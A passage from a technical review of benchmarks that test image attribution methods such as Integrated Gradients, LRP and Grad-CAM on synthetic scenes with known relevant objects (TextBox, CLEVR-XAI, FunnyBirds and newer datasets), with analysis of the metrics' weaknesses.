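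For six of the seven rules, the network labelled new images from most buckets without error. Under the other rule, conditional 4, it did so for four of the ten buckets. The lowest accuracy in any bucket was 0.90, under conditional 3, on images with both boxes and a B. Most errors occurred in images with two or three objects, where it is also hardest for a map to highlight the right objects.

### Two scores for each map

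Kim and colleagues measure how much of a map's attribution mass falls on the relevant objects and how much falls on the irrelevant ones, with the rest falling on the background. A map succeeds if more than half of the total mass is on the relevant objects, and it fails if more is on the irrelevant objects than on the relevant ones.

Suppose a map of the image above has 0.35 of its mass on the boxes, 0.40 on the letter and 0.25 on the background. The map fails because the letter has more mass than the boxes. If the letter had 0.20 and the background 0.45, the map would neither succeed nor fail. The boxes would stand out from the letter, but the background would have the largest share of the mass.

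Kim and colleagues count successes only in buckets that contain both relevant and irrelevant objects, because a map cannot highlight the wrong object when every object is relevant. The both-boxes rule has two such buckets, one showing both boxes with an A and the other showing both boxes with a B.

They tested fifteen methods, counting variants. Besides those described earlier, these include Deep Taylor Decomposition, a relative of LRP, and DeConvNet, a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation. DeConvNet drops negative signals during the backward pass but ignores whether the unit was active.

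### When one object is relevant

With the two simple rules, most methods had more than half of their mass on the relevant object on average, but Gradient, SmoothGrad, DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation did not. Only DeepLIFT with its Rescale rule, which divides the change in a neuron's output by the change in its input, succeeded in every counted bucket under both simple rules.

The black background partly explains this ranking. Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline assign zero attribution to black pixels, so all of their attribution falls on the white objects. If the image contains only the large box, both methods score a perfect 1 for any network whose map isn't blank, even a random network. Averages that include such images overstate how well these methods select an object.

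The four weak methods do not multiply by the input, so their maps can spread scores over the whole image. The large box covers 100 of the 4,096 pixels, so its pixels must score about 40 times as high as the others on average to hold half of the mass. If they scored ten times as high, the box would hold only 0.20 of the mass, although a person would see at once which object the map marked.

Scattered background scores are only part of the explanation. IoU uses only the highest-scoring pixels, which excludes most of those scores, yet a few methods from the weak group still had an average IoU below 0.5.

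Adding irrelevant objects lowered the mass on the relevant object for every method, although the rule stayed the same. Under the large-box rule, for example, adding a letter reduced the mass on the box. As the number of objects in an image increased, scores fell on the relevant objects and rose on the irrelevant ones. IoU hardly showed this effect because it ignores everything below its cut-off.

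So even a method that selects the right object on average can do so less clearly in a crowded scene. TextBox images contain at most three objects, while photographs of streets or kitchens often contain dozens.

### When several objects matter

With the complex rules, the mass on the relevant objects fell for all methods. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached an average of 0.5. Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP, which had done reasonably well on the simple rules, fell further. Every method's average IoU was below 0.5. Almost all methods met the definition of failure in more than half of the buckets, which rarely happened with the simple rules.

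LRP with the epsilon rule was the only method that succeeded in every counted bucket of a complex rule. It did so when the label depended on both boxes, a rule with two counted buckets. Kim and colleagues also tested LRP-z, which is the epsilon rule with $\epsilon$ set to zero, and it did not succeed in both buckets. Since $\epsilon$ is normally tiny, the epsilon rule probably succeeded only narrowly.

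Results also varied greatly between buckets. Under conditional 2, the letter matters only if the large box is absent. Most methods succeeded on images with a small box and a letter, where the letter is relevant, but all failed in buckets where the large box made the letter irrelevant. A method that favours the letter regardless of what the network does would produce this pattern, and its successes would not be evidence of how the network decides.

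Thirteen of the fifteen methods had their lowest score under conditional 2 on images with the large box and a B. The network outputs 0 for these images because the small box is missing. Kim and colleagues expect the attribution map to mark the large box, but most methods assigned more attribution to the letter.

For Integrated Gradients and Shapley-based methods, some of this follows from how they define credit. In the toy version of this rule with an empty baseline, both give the letter a score of ½ and the large box a score of −½ for the label 1. If the metric uses absolute values, each object holds half of the mass, so even an exactly computed map cannot score above 0.5. If the metric counts only positive scores, the result depends on which label the map explains, because the letter holds all the mass for the label 1 and the box holds all of it for the label 0.

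The mass score also depends on object size. Suppose a map gives every white pixel the same score and the background zero, so it contains no information about the network. For an image with all three objects, its mass on the relevant ones depends only on their areas, as the table shows for two invented letter sizes.

| Rule | Relevant objects | Letter of 60 pixels | Letter of 250 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
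| Large box | large box | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Letter | letter | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Both boxes, conditional 1 and 2 | both boxes | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Conditional 3 | small box and letter | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Conditional 4 | large box and letter | 0.91 | 0.96 |

This map would succeed for five of the seven rules with the smaller letter and for three with the larger one. A result for one rule is therefore hard to interpret until we know what such a map would score.

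Kim and colleagues also compare the mean score per pixel on relevant and irrelevant objects, which removes the effect of size. With the large-box rule, the relevant object had the higher mean in every bucket for every method. With the letter rule, some methods gave irrelevant objects a slightly higher mean in some buckets. With the complex rules, irrelevant objects sometimes had a much higher mean. The map in the table would give all objects equal means, so differences in area cannot produce these reversals, which makes them the better evidence that the methods highlight the wrong object.

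### The two clear passers of the sanity checks

Adebayo and colleagues found that Gradient and Grad-CAM passed both randomisation tests. Kim and colleagues call their experiments orthogonal to those tests, and point out that methods that pass the tests still fail in some cases.

Gradient averaged below 0.5 even with one relevant object, and it stayed low with the complex rules. Its average was in the same weak group as Guided Backpropagation's, which fails the randomisation tests. Integrated Gradients, which passes or fails those tests depending on whether one keeps the signs, scored higher than both methods that clearly pass. The ranking by attribution mass is therefore very different from the ranking by sanity check. The higher score does not make Integrated Gradients more faithful than Gradient, because the black background helps it for the reasons given above.

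Grad-CAM did reasonably well with one relevant object and much worse with several. The larger network may explain part of the drop. Each convolutional layer moves its filters two pixels at a time, which roughly halves the width and height of the grid. A 64-pixel-wide image becomes a grid of about 8 by 8 cells after three layers and about 4 by 4 after four, when each cell covers some 16 by 16 pixels. If Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, as it normally does, it could highlight the right cells and still score below one half. If it highlights only the cell that contains the large box, 100 of the 256 highlighted pixels belong to the box, for a mass of 0.39. If the two boxes lie in different cells and it highlights both cells equally, the mass is 116/512, or 0.23.

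Grad-CAM also did worse with complex rules on AlexNet and VGG16, two standard designs that do not gain a layer when the rule becomes harder, so the grid cannot fully explain the worse results.

### Other networks and backgrounds

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiments on AlexNet and VGG16 with all methods except DeepLIFT, whose software did not support the max-pooling layers in these networks. Every method's average and worst-bucket scores fell when the rule became complex, so the drop in the main experiment is not limited to the small networks.

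They also tried adversarially trained networks, which learn from images altered slightly to cause mistakes. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli had suggested that Gradient ignores irrelevant objects better on such networks. Gradient and SmoothGrad improved with the simple rules, but the scores of all methods still dropped sharply with the complex rules, where objects interact, even on these networks.

Two more experiments replaced the black background. In one, every background pixel had random colour values of up to 150 out of 255. In the other, the background was a photograph of a baseball stadium, with the same white letter and boxes on top. The networks learned these tasks too, with accuracies between 0.93 and 0.99 on the stadium images. In both experiments, the worst-bucket scores were lower than on the black background. They were lowest on the stadium images, where every method scored far below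 0.5 in its worst bucket, even with the simple rules.

In the stadium images, methods that multiply by the input lose their advantage because their scores for the background are no longer zero. The result doesn't show that these methods prefer the wrong object, since much of the lost attribution mass went to the background.

Kim and colleagues infer from these results that scores on black images are roughly an optimistic upper bound for more realistic tasks. In their slides, they make the stronger claim that a method that fails the synthetic tasks will not be as effective on real ones. The two changes of background support this. But photographs also differ from TextBox images in other ways, some of which could help a method. For example, a dog that fills half of a photograph covers many Grad-CAM cells, while the small box covers a fraction of one.

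### Different rules, similar maps

People usually want a map because they don't know what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues turn this into a test in their slides by showing one image with its maps from four networks and asking whether any of the networks relies only on the letter. For that image, two of them do. Of the other two, one relies on the large box and the other on both boxes.

The Integrated Gradients maps don't show which rule a network had learned. For four images from different buckets, Kim and colleagues compared the maps of networks that had learned different rules, and essentially every object was highlighted in every map. In one of the images, the large box looked like the most important object even for networks that did not use it there. Example maps from Gradient, LRP-z and DeepLIFT had the same problem.

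This test is harder than the label randomisation test. An attribution method can produce different maps for a properly trained network and one that has memorised shuffled labels, but still produce maps that look the same for two networks that have learned different sensible rules. A developer who wants to know whether a network uses the glove or the bat needs a method that can tell the second pair apart.

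Yona and Greenfeld's example maps seem to contradict this, since Gradient marked the digit or the added shape depending on what the network had learned to recognise. Their tasks had one relevant object each, and methods also do better on TextBox in that case. On this point, however, both papers rely on a handful of pictures judged by eye, and neither reports how often viewers could identify the right rule. A viewer may also miss differences in the scores. If the box scores 0.6 and the letter 0.4 for one network and the reverse for another, both objects light up in both maps, although a program could tell the maps apart.

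### What the design leaves open

The relevant objects share one score, so a map can score well without marking all of them. Under the both-boxes rule, a map with its entire mass on the large box scores a perfect 1, even though the small box is just as necessary. The mean score per pixel has the same weakness, because it pools the two boxes. A map that spreads its scores evenly over both boxes puts only 16/116, or 14%, of its mass on the small one, because that box has fewer pixels. Scoring each box separately would show whether a method had found both.

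Accuracy also measures a network's behaviour only on the kinds of image it was tested on. Under the letter rule, every training and test image contains a letter, so a network could get every label right by learning "0 if there is an A, otherwise 1". It would never need to detect a B, and removing either object from an image with a B and a box might not change its answer. Kim and colleagues would still expect the map to mark the B. The both-boxes and large-box rules avoid this problem because their networks were given all twelve combinations.

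Attribution methods explain the network's score for a label, but Kim and colleagues verify only the label. Suppose the network gives label 1 a score of 6 for an image with both boxes and an A, and a score of 5 when the letter is removed. The label is 1 in both cases, so the letter counts as irrelevant, but the score depends on it, so a faithful map should put some mass there. Some of the mass that looks misplaced in the SMERF results may therefore be accurate, and near-perfect accuracy in every bucket cannot show how much. A map that puts more mass on the letter than on the boxes is still wrong, unless the letter also changes the score more than the boxes do.

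Images labeled 0 require another choice. Under the both-boxes rule, an image with only the large box gets a 0 because the small box is missing. A missing object has no pixels, so Kim and colleagues specify no object to focus on, and the score for relevant objects comes from only three of the twelve buckets. Under conditional 2, an image with the large box and an A also gets a 0 because the small box is missing, but the large box counts as relevant. Without the large box, the network's answer depends on the letter, and an A also gives 0. The target regions for conditional rules thus follow the steps of the written rule, and defining relevance by the effect of removing an object would sometimes give different regions for the same network.

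### Newer tests with designed rules

Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses several of these gaps using data other than TextBox. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) train networks on inputs combined by logical gates such as AND and OR, and their data include every possible combination of inputs. An absent object is an input with its own value in these data, so an attribution method can give it a score. They distinguish minimal sets, the smallest sets of inputs that determine the class, from the maximal set, which contains every input that carries relevant information.

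When both inputs to an AND rule are off, either one is enough to determine the answer, so there are two minimal sets of one input each, and the maximal set contains both. "No object to focus on" is therefore neither a minimal nor a maximal answer. It arises because the inputs are shown as pictures, where an absent object has no location.

Schwenke and Atzmueller also add an input that never affects the class, and require that it score no higher than any input in a minimal set. On TextBox, this test would reject some maps that pass by attribution mass. For example, under the both-boxes rule, a map with 0.90 on the large box, 0 on the small box and 0.10 on the letter passes by mass but fails this test, because the irrelevant letter scores higher than a necessary box. In their earlier experiments, many methods gave the uninformative input a positive score or a score that varied strongly, and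 no method captured all the required information in every scenario. They now also score pairs of inputs, because a single score per input doesn't show how two inputs work together.

The gap between label and score disappears if the experimenter measures the score directly. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, define the true importance of a component $S_j$ as the change in the model's output when they remove it:

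$$g_j=f(x)-f(x\setminus S_j)$$

They build on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds by Hesse and colleagues in which parts such as the beak, wings and tail determine the class. In one experiment they reduce the birds to white silhouettes on black. The training images include birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not produce a kind of image that is new to the network. Under five of the seven SMERF rules, removing the letter can produce such an image.

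Since $g_j$ comes from the model itself, it is defined even when the model makes mistakes. This matters for their silhouette classifier, whose F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, was 0.89. It also gives each component an amount, whereas SMERF only divides objects into relevant and irrelevant. One of their measures compares the amounts in the map, $e_j$, with the true ones:

$$\text{SIM}=\sum_j\min(e_j,g_j)$$

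If both boxes matter equally and the amounts add up to 1, the map with 0.90 on the large box and 0.10 on the letter gets 0.5, while a map that divides its scores equally between the boxes gets 1.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues report significant limitations in the nine methods they tested on images, time series and tables. Their definition has the same limitation as occlusion, because both objects would count as unimportant under an "either object" rule. Each image also contains only one bird, so the experiment tests whether a method finds the right part of an object, not whether it picks the right object among several.

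Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, provide a large-scale counterpart to the look-alike maps. They trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, on none. Networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark. Their AUROC, a measure of accuracy on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the label.

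The maps barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues divided the average score in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. For Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP and two other methods, the ratio was around 2 when the test image had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, whichever network they explained. The presence of the watermark accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, while whether it had been informative or uninformative in training accounted for only 2% to 3%.

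They then reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The images contained the same information, and the networks were about as accurate as before. Yet LRP with the epsilon rule now assigned less relevance to the watermark's area than to the same area without a watermark, and so did Integrated Gradients for networks trained on images with watermarks. These methods respond strongly to the numerical value of a pixel. In TextBox, the objects are white and have the highest values, so the good results of Integrated Gradients and LRP with simple rules may partly depend on the colour scheme. Running SMERF with black objects on a white background would test this.

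Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps depend far more on what stands out in the test image than on what the network has learned. But their results are also consistent with the networks' scores depending on the watermark, in which case a faithful map would highlight it. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may need to process the watermark in order to discount it, and a watermark may disrupt a network that has never seen one. The experiment measures how well each network classifies, but not how much each score changes when the watermark is removed.

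*COCOLogic-V2* (2026) applies ten designed logical rules to the objects in COCO photographs. One requires a traffic light together with a bicycle, bus or train. Others involve counting objects or comparing their numbers. The dataset includes images that miss a rule by a single condition. These could serve the same purpose as neighbouring buckets in TextBox, because a network that labels them correctly probably does not rely on a shortcut. *COCOLogic-V2* tests inductive reasoning, not attribution maps. Using it to test maps would raise the problem of absence again, because one rule requires at least two cows, elephants or sheep and no person.

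## Rendered scenes where a question selects the relevant object

Each of Kim and colleagues' networks follows a single rule, so a map that always highlights certain objects can score well on some rules by luck. That is harder with a network that answers questions about pictures, because the relevant object changes with the question, for example from the cyan ball to the red cube in the same picture. Arras and colleagues built their benchmark, CLEVR-XAI, on such questions.

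The scenes follow the design of CLEVR, a dataset for testing visual reasoning. Cubes, balls and cylinders are placed at random on a plain grey surface and often partly hide one another. They come in eight colours, two sizes and two materials (shiny metal and dull rubber). Arras and colleagues rendered 10,000 new scenes with 3 to 10 objects each, and generated 39,761 simple questions and 100,000 complex ones. Simple questions ask for the colour, shape, size or material of one object. Complex questions may also involve counting, comparisons and positions.

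The attribution methods were tested on a Relation Network trained on the original CLEVR data. Four convolutional layers turn the image into a coarse grid of features, and a separate part of the network processes the question. The network combines every pair of grid cells with the question, adds up the results and outputs one of 28 answers. It correctly answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones.

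### From a question to a target mask

Every CLEVR question comes with a program that computes the answer in small steps from a list of the objects in the scene. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program keeps only the objects that fit the description, checks that exactly one is left, and looks up the material of that object, which is the target. To find the target's exact pixels, Arras and colleagues rendered each scene a second time without lights, giving every object its own flat colour.

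Complex questions have no single obvious target. One of the paper's examples concerns the objects that are the same size as a shiny ball. Its program runs through these steps before the answer:

| Step | Objects returned |
|---|---|
| Keep the shiny objects | all shiny objects, including the ball and a large purple cylinder |
| Keep the balls | the small brown ball |
| Check that only one is left | the small brown ball |
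| Find the others of the same size | a grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube, all small |

Arras and colleagues derive three rival masks from such a program:

- The Unique mask contains only objects that the program singles out, here the brown ball.
- The Unique First-non-empty mask adds the last set of objects that the program found before the answer. Here that brings in the three other small objects.
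- The Union mask contains every object that any step returned, so it also includes the large purple cylinder.

Suppose the question asks how many other objects have the ball's size. The Unique mask leaves out the grey cube, although removing the cube would change the answer. The large purple cylinder could be removed without changing the answer, but the Union mask includes it because the program checks it before excluding it. In this case, the middle mask best matches the effect of removing objects. About a tenth of the complex questions have no Unique mask because their programs never single out an object.

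### Scores on simple questions

The masks divide each method's attribution mass among the target, the other objects and the background. Arras and colleagues report the mass on the target and the mass on all objects together, and the other two shares can be calculated by subtraction. The table covers correctly answered simple questions and leaves out VarGrad, a method related to SmoothGrad with similar scores. Excitation Backprop is LRP with only positive contributions in every layer. The row labelled LRP uses the same rule except at the input layer, where its rule accounts for the range of possible pixel values.

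| Method | Mass on target | Mass on other objects | Mass on background | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.52 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
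| Gradient×Input | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| DeConvNet | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The average target covers 428 of the image's 16,384 pixels, and all the objects together cover 2,654. A map that marked every object evenly and ignored the question would put roughly 0.16 of its mass on the target. Every method except Grad-CAM does better than that, most by a wide margin, so their maps respond to the question.

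The three leading methods put at least 90% of their mass on objects, including objects other than the target. When LRP and Integrated Gradients miss the target, the mass lands mainly on other objects. This is more misleading than mass on the background because the map still looks tidy. Integrated Gradients puts 26% of its mass on the wrong objects, more than any other method in the table.

Mass on the background also obscures how well a method distinguishes the target from other objects. Dividing the mass on the target by the mass on all objects gives about 0.89 for LRP, 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation, 0.74 for Gradient and 0.73 for Integrated Gradients. By this measure, Integrated Gradients is no better than Gradient at distinguishing the target, and it ranks higher in the table because it puts less mass on the background.

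### A reversal of the sanity checks

Guided Backpropagation fails the randomisation tests that Gradient and Grad-CAM pass, yet it puts more mass on the target than Gradient and far more than Grad-CAM. Arras and colleagues describe their results as the exact opposite of those of Adebayo and colleagues. They suspect that randomisation tests are too far removed from the actual prediction to rank methods, because the tests measure how a map changes when the network is altered, whereas CLEVR-XAI changes neither the network nor the images.

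However, the reversal between Guided Backpropagation and Gradient depends on the target's size. When the target covered more than 1,000 pixels, Gradient scored 0.82 and Guided Backpropagation 0.76. LRP still scored highest, at 0.91, and Grad-CAM still scored lowest, at 0.29. On rank accuracy, Guided Backpropagation still scored higher than Gradient for these large targets, at 0.63 to 0.55.

Gradient's mass scores also vary more from question to question, with a standard deviation of 0.35 over all simple questions, compared with 0.20 for Guided Backpropagation. One reason may be that the scored map contains fourth powers of the derivatives, because the best setting for Gradient squared each derivative and the pooling of the colour channels squared the result again. A pixel whose derivative is three times as large as another's therefore gets 81 times the score, so a few extreme pixels can determine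 whether the map succeeds.

Grad-CAM fails for a more structural reason. The four convolutional layers shrink the 128-by-128 image to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each of which covers more pixels than the average small target. The network also computes these features before it combines them with the question. The question can therefore affect a Grad-CAM map only through the weight of each feature map, which Grad-CAM computes by averaging the gradient over the whole grid. A feature map that responds to cyan then highlights a cyan cube as readily as the cyan ball in the question. Arras and colleagues also blame the averaging, which they say dilutes the gradient.

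Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly change when the weights in the later layers are randomized, so it is less obvious how the method can select the target. The network's design may explain this. The question influences which ReLU units are active after the convolutional layers, and the backward signal passes only through active units. A map could therefore depend on the question even if it depended little on the exact values of those later weights.

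The same reasoning applies to LRP, whose best-scoring rule is the one that Sixt and colleagues found insensitive to the later layers. Arras and colleagues reply that they saw no such problem in their 12-layer network and that it may become serious only in much deeper ones. But their experiment cannot show whether a map depends on the chosen output, because they explain only the answer that the network gave. A method that returned the same map for "metal" and for "rubber" would lose no points, as long as the map marked the object that the question was about.

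### Settings chosen with the masks in hand

Arras and colleagues used the target masks to choose each method's variant and the way it pools the colour channels, then reported the best result on the same questions. They acknowledge this and note that ordinary users have no masks for tuning. The scores therefore show what each method can achieve with well-chosen settings, and several of them drop sharply otherwise.

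The clearest case is Integrated Gradients, which scores 0.71 with a grey baseline made from the average colour of the training images, but 0.27 with the black baseline its inventors used. The grey baseline nearly cancels the grey floor, which explains much of the method's 97% on objects. A black baseline helped it in the same way on Kim and colleagues' black images. Arras and colleagues expect that Gradient×Input would have gained similarly if they had shifted the pixel values to average zero.

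SmoothGrad did best with 300 noisy copies and little noise. With the settings its inventors recommend, its attribution mass would have been at least 0.10 lower, little better than Gradient's. Guided Backpropagation's attribution mass fell by about 0.10 when its modified rule applied only to the convolutional layers.

LRP's results depend just as much on which rule it uses. LRP with the epsilon rule in every layer performed very poorly here, although it did comparatively well on one of Kim and colleagues' complex rules. The results can also depend on how the network is implemented. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) reuses CLEVR-XAI to compare LRP and Excitation Backprop maps before and after restructuring a network. It leaves out Gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation because restructuring doesn't affect them.

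LRP, the winning method, is connected to the benchmark's makers. In *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, an article from the Berlin research institute BIFOLD, Samek says that LRP came out of his project with Klaus-Robert Müller and that he was very happy with its result. Every method could be run with its best settings, so the connection doesn't suggest unfair treatment, but a ranking by other researchers would carry more weight. In one such ranking, *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) also scored maps by attribution mass and found that SmoothGrad beat both LRP and Grad-CAM on brain scans with known target regions.

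### Whether the network used the target

The masks come from the program, which the network doesn't run, so they may leave out evidence the network uses. For example, the network might use a shadow to recognise a shape, but the masks exclude shadows. Arras and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation with only colour questions, because an object's colour is visible only on the object itself. The scores barely changed for the best methods. LRP went from 0.85 to 0.87, Excitation Backprop from 0.80 to 0.82 and Integrated Gradients from 0.71 to 0.70. Guided Backpropagation rose more, from 0.58 to 0.64.

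They conclude that the network focuses on the target whatever the question asks. This is plausible, but their check relies on attribution maps, and the masks are supposed to test whether those maps show where the network looks. The scenes themselves provide better evidence. Their colours, materials and positions are random, so the other objects reveal almost nothing about the target's colour, and a network that ignored the target could not get 98.2% right. As with Kim and colleagues' networks, the score for the answer may still depend on other objects. Rendering a scene again without one of the irrelevant objects would measure that directly.

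A wrong answer shows why the check matters. The network answered "brown" when asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, and every method put 0.0 of its mass on the ball. Arras and colleagues infer from the maps that the network relied on a small brown cylinder instead. The answer fits this reading, so the maps were probably right even though they missed the expected object. In another scene the network answered "brown" for a red ball, and LRP put 0.88 of its mass on the ball. There the network seems to have found the right object but got its colour wrong.

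Because of such cases, the scores include only questions the network answered correctly. Even when it answers correctly, a network with low confidence may rely on several objects. When Arras and colleagues kept only answers with a probability above 0.99999, the score for LRP rose to 0.90 and the score for Guided Backpropagation to 0.63. Some of the mass on other objects may therefore be there because the network used those objects.

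### Questions that involve several objects

For complex questions, Arras and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen on simple questions. They left out counting questions, which the network answered less reliably, and questions about whether an object exists when the correct answer is "no", because no object matches. The last row below shows roughly what a map that covered all objects evenly would score, calculated from the average mask sizes over all complex questions.

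| Attribution mass | Unique | Unique First-non-empty | Union | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Gradient | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| DeConvNet | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
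| Grad-CAM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Even map of all objects | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 1.00 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order under all three masks, so the ranking doesn't depend on which mask is correct, but the size of the scores does. On average, a Union mask contains 4.8 of a scene's 6.5 objects, and a map that didn't depend on the question would score higher on it than Guided Backpropagation does. So only the two narrower masks are much use for testing whether a method selects objects.

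Arras and colleagues stress that even under the Unique mask, LRP, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation score at most 0.08 lower than on simple questions, or score higher. The contrast with the collapse under Kim and colleagues' complex rules is smaller than it looks, because the Unique mask covers two objects on average. This doubles the score of a map that spreads relevance evenly, from 0.16 to 0.32, so an equal score under this mask means weaker selection of the relevant objects. As in Kim and colleagues' tests, the target objects also share one score, which can hide a missed object.

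### Birds with removable parts

In CLEVR-XAI, the question determines which object should matter. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) instead measure what affects the network's output by removing things from a rendered scene. Their images show 50 invented bird species, each a unique combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, among random background objects. They trained networks on 50,000 images and tested them on 500.

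Hesse and colleagues removed a part by rendering the same bird without it, so the network saw no grey patch or blur that could affect its output. They also removed a random number of parts in half of the training images. When an incomplete bird could belong to several species, they treated all of them as equally correct during training.

Two of their six tests bear most directly on choosing between regions. The single-deletion test removes each part in turn and records how far the class score falls. It then compares the order of these falls with the order of the parts' scores in the map, using Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$, and reports

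$$\text{SD}=\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\bar\rho$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average over the test images. A value of 0.5 means that the map says nothing about which parts matter more. A map that ranked all five parts correctly except for swapping the top two would have $\rho=0.9$ and score 0.95.

The target-sensitivity test checks whether the map changes with the output, which CLEVR-XAI does not establish. If a bird shares its beak and wings with species A, and its tail and feet with species B, the map for A should assign more importance to the beak and wings than the map for B does, and the reverse should hold for the tail and feet. Random maps would score about 0.5, and a method that returned the same map for both species would score 0. Hesse and colleagues use only images where removing A's parts lowers the network's score for A more than removing B's parts does, and the reverse holds for B.

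The table gives single deletion first and target sensitivity second.

| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67, 0.92 | 0.59, 0.98 | 0.65, 0.91 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.55, 0.69 | 0.54, 0.80 | 0.51, 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75, 0.93 | 0.55, 0.78 | 0.70, 0.48 |
| LRP for transformers | not tested | not tested | 0.74, 0.95 |

Grad-CAM is the weakest method on CLEVR-XAI. It is the best of these methods on VGG16, but on the transformer ViT-B/16 it is no better than chance at telling species apart. How well it selects a region evidently depends a great deal on the network.

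Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 selects the right parts much better than it weights them. Its target sensitivity is 0.98, so it almost always moves its scores towards the right species' parts. But its single-deletion score is 0.59, which corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.18 with the parts' measured importance. The best single-deletion score among all 24 combinations of network and method was 0.79, from RISE, which hides random areas of the image and measures how the output changes. Hesse and colleagues call this kind of correctness a weakness of every method they examined.

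The signs of attribution scores also matter for selecting the relevant object. Taking absolute values of the Integrated Gradients scores lowered target sensitivity from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on ViT-B/16. The researchers suspect that negative scores help to identify regions that don't belong to a class. CLEVR-XAI's scoring squares negative values or sets them to zero, so this information cannot improve a method's score.

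Hesse and colleagues did not test Gradient or Guided Backpropagation, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the reversal on CLEVR-XAI. Each of their images contains one bird, and the tests mostly compare its parts. Single deletion also assumes that each part contributes separately, though they acknowledge that this may not be true of a real network.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept using FunnyBirds to evaluate new models. *SIC* (2025) introduces a classifier designed to explain itself through similarities, and reports a target sensitivity of 0.95 but a single-deletion score of 0.72. BagNet, an older classifier that adds up evidence from small image patches, had scored 0.99 and 0.76 on the same measures. In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2026) apply the FunnyBirds approach to synthetic medical images, where the experimenter controls the attributes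 behind each diagnosis and can test whether an explanation is correct and whether it distinguishes one outcome from another.

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) creates images with several competing objects by placing circles, squares and triangles on crowded pages from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Some of the shapes are very small, which is hard for coarse maps like Grad-CAM's. The paper assumes that the network's decision depends on the shapes, which is a weaker guarantee than measuring what happens when a shape is removed.

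*Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) keeps the question but replaces the rendered scene with a photograph. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, received COCO photographs with their labelled objects, wrote a question and named the object needed to answer it. These questions resemble CLEVR-XAI's simple questions, but the target is GPT-4o's judgement about where a model ought to look, so it defines an expected region. CLEVR-XAI derives its target from a program that also determines the correct answer.

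Questions about whether one object is left of, right of, above or below another need a different kind of score, because both objects matter and the attribution mass inside a mask would not show whether the map reflects the relation between them. For these questions, *CREG* (2026) measures the direction of the attribution mass from the reference object.

*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) introduces PseudoKitchens, a dataset of photorealistic rendered kitchens with exact masks for every ingredient. A network has to identify a recipe from the ingredients on display. The paper uses the dataset for models that reason through named concepts, but it could also be used to test attribution maps. Such a test could combine several relevant objects, realistic clutter and the removal of objects by rendering the scene again without them. Neither CLEVR-XAI nor FunnyBirds combines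 all three.

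## Composite photographs and disconnected networks

Drawn and rendered scenes let experimenters control every object, but most image classifiers learn from photographs. Experimenters can keep some of that control by using composite photographs, made either by adding one known feature to a real photograph or by tiling several photographs into a grid.

### Features planted in photographs

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, onto photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, a setup much like Yona and Greenfeld's later image pairs. Deleting the object reduced the object network's accuracy to 9.7%, no better than guessing, while the scene network's accuracy rose from 94.0% to 95.5%.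 The object network therefore relies on the object far more than the scene network does.

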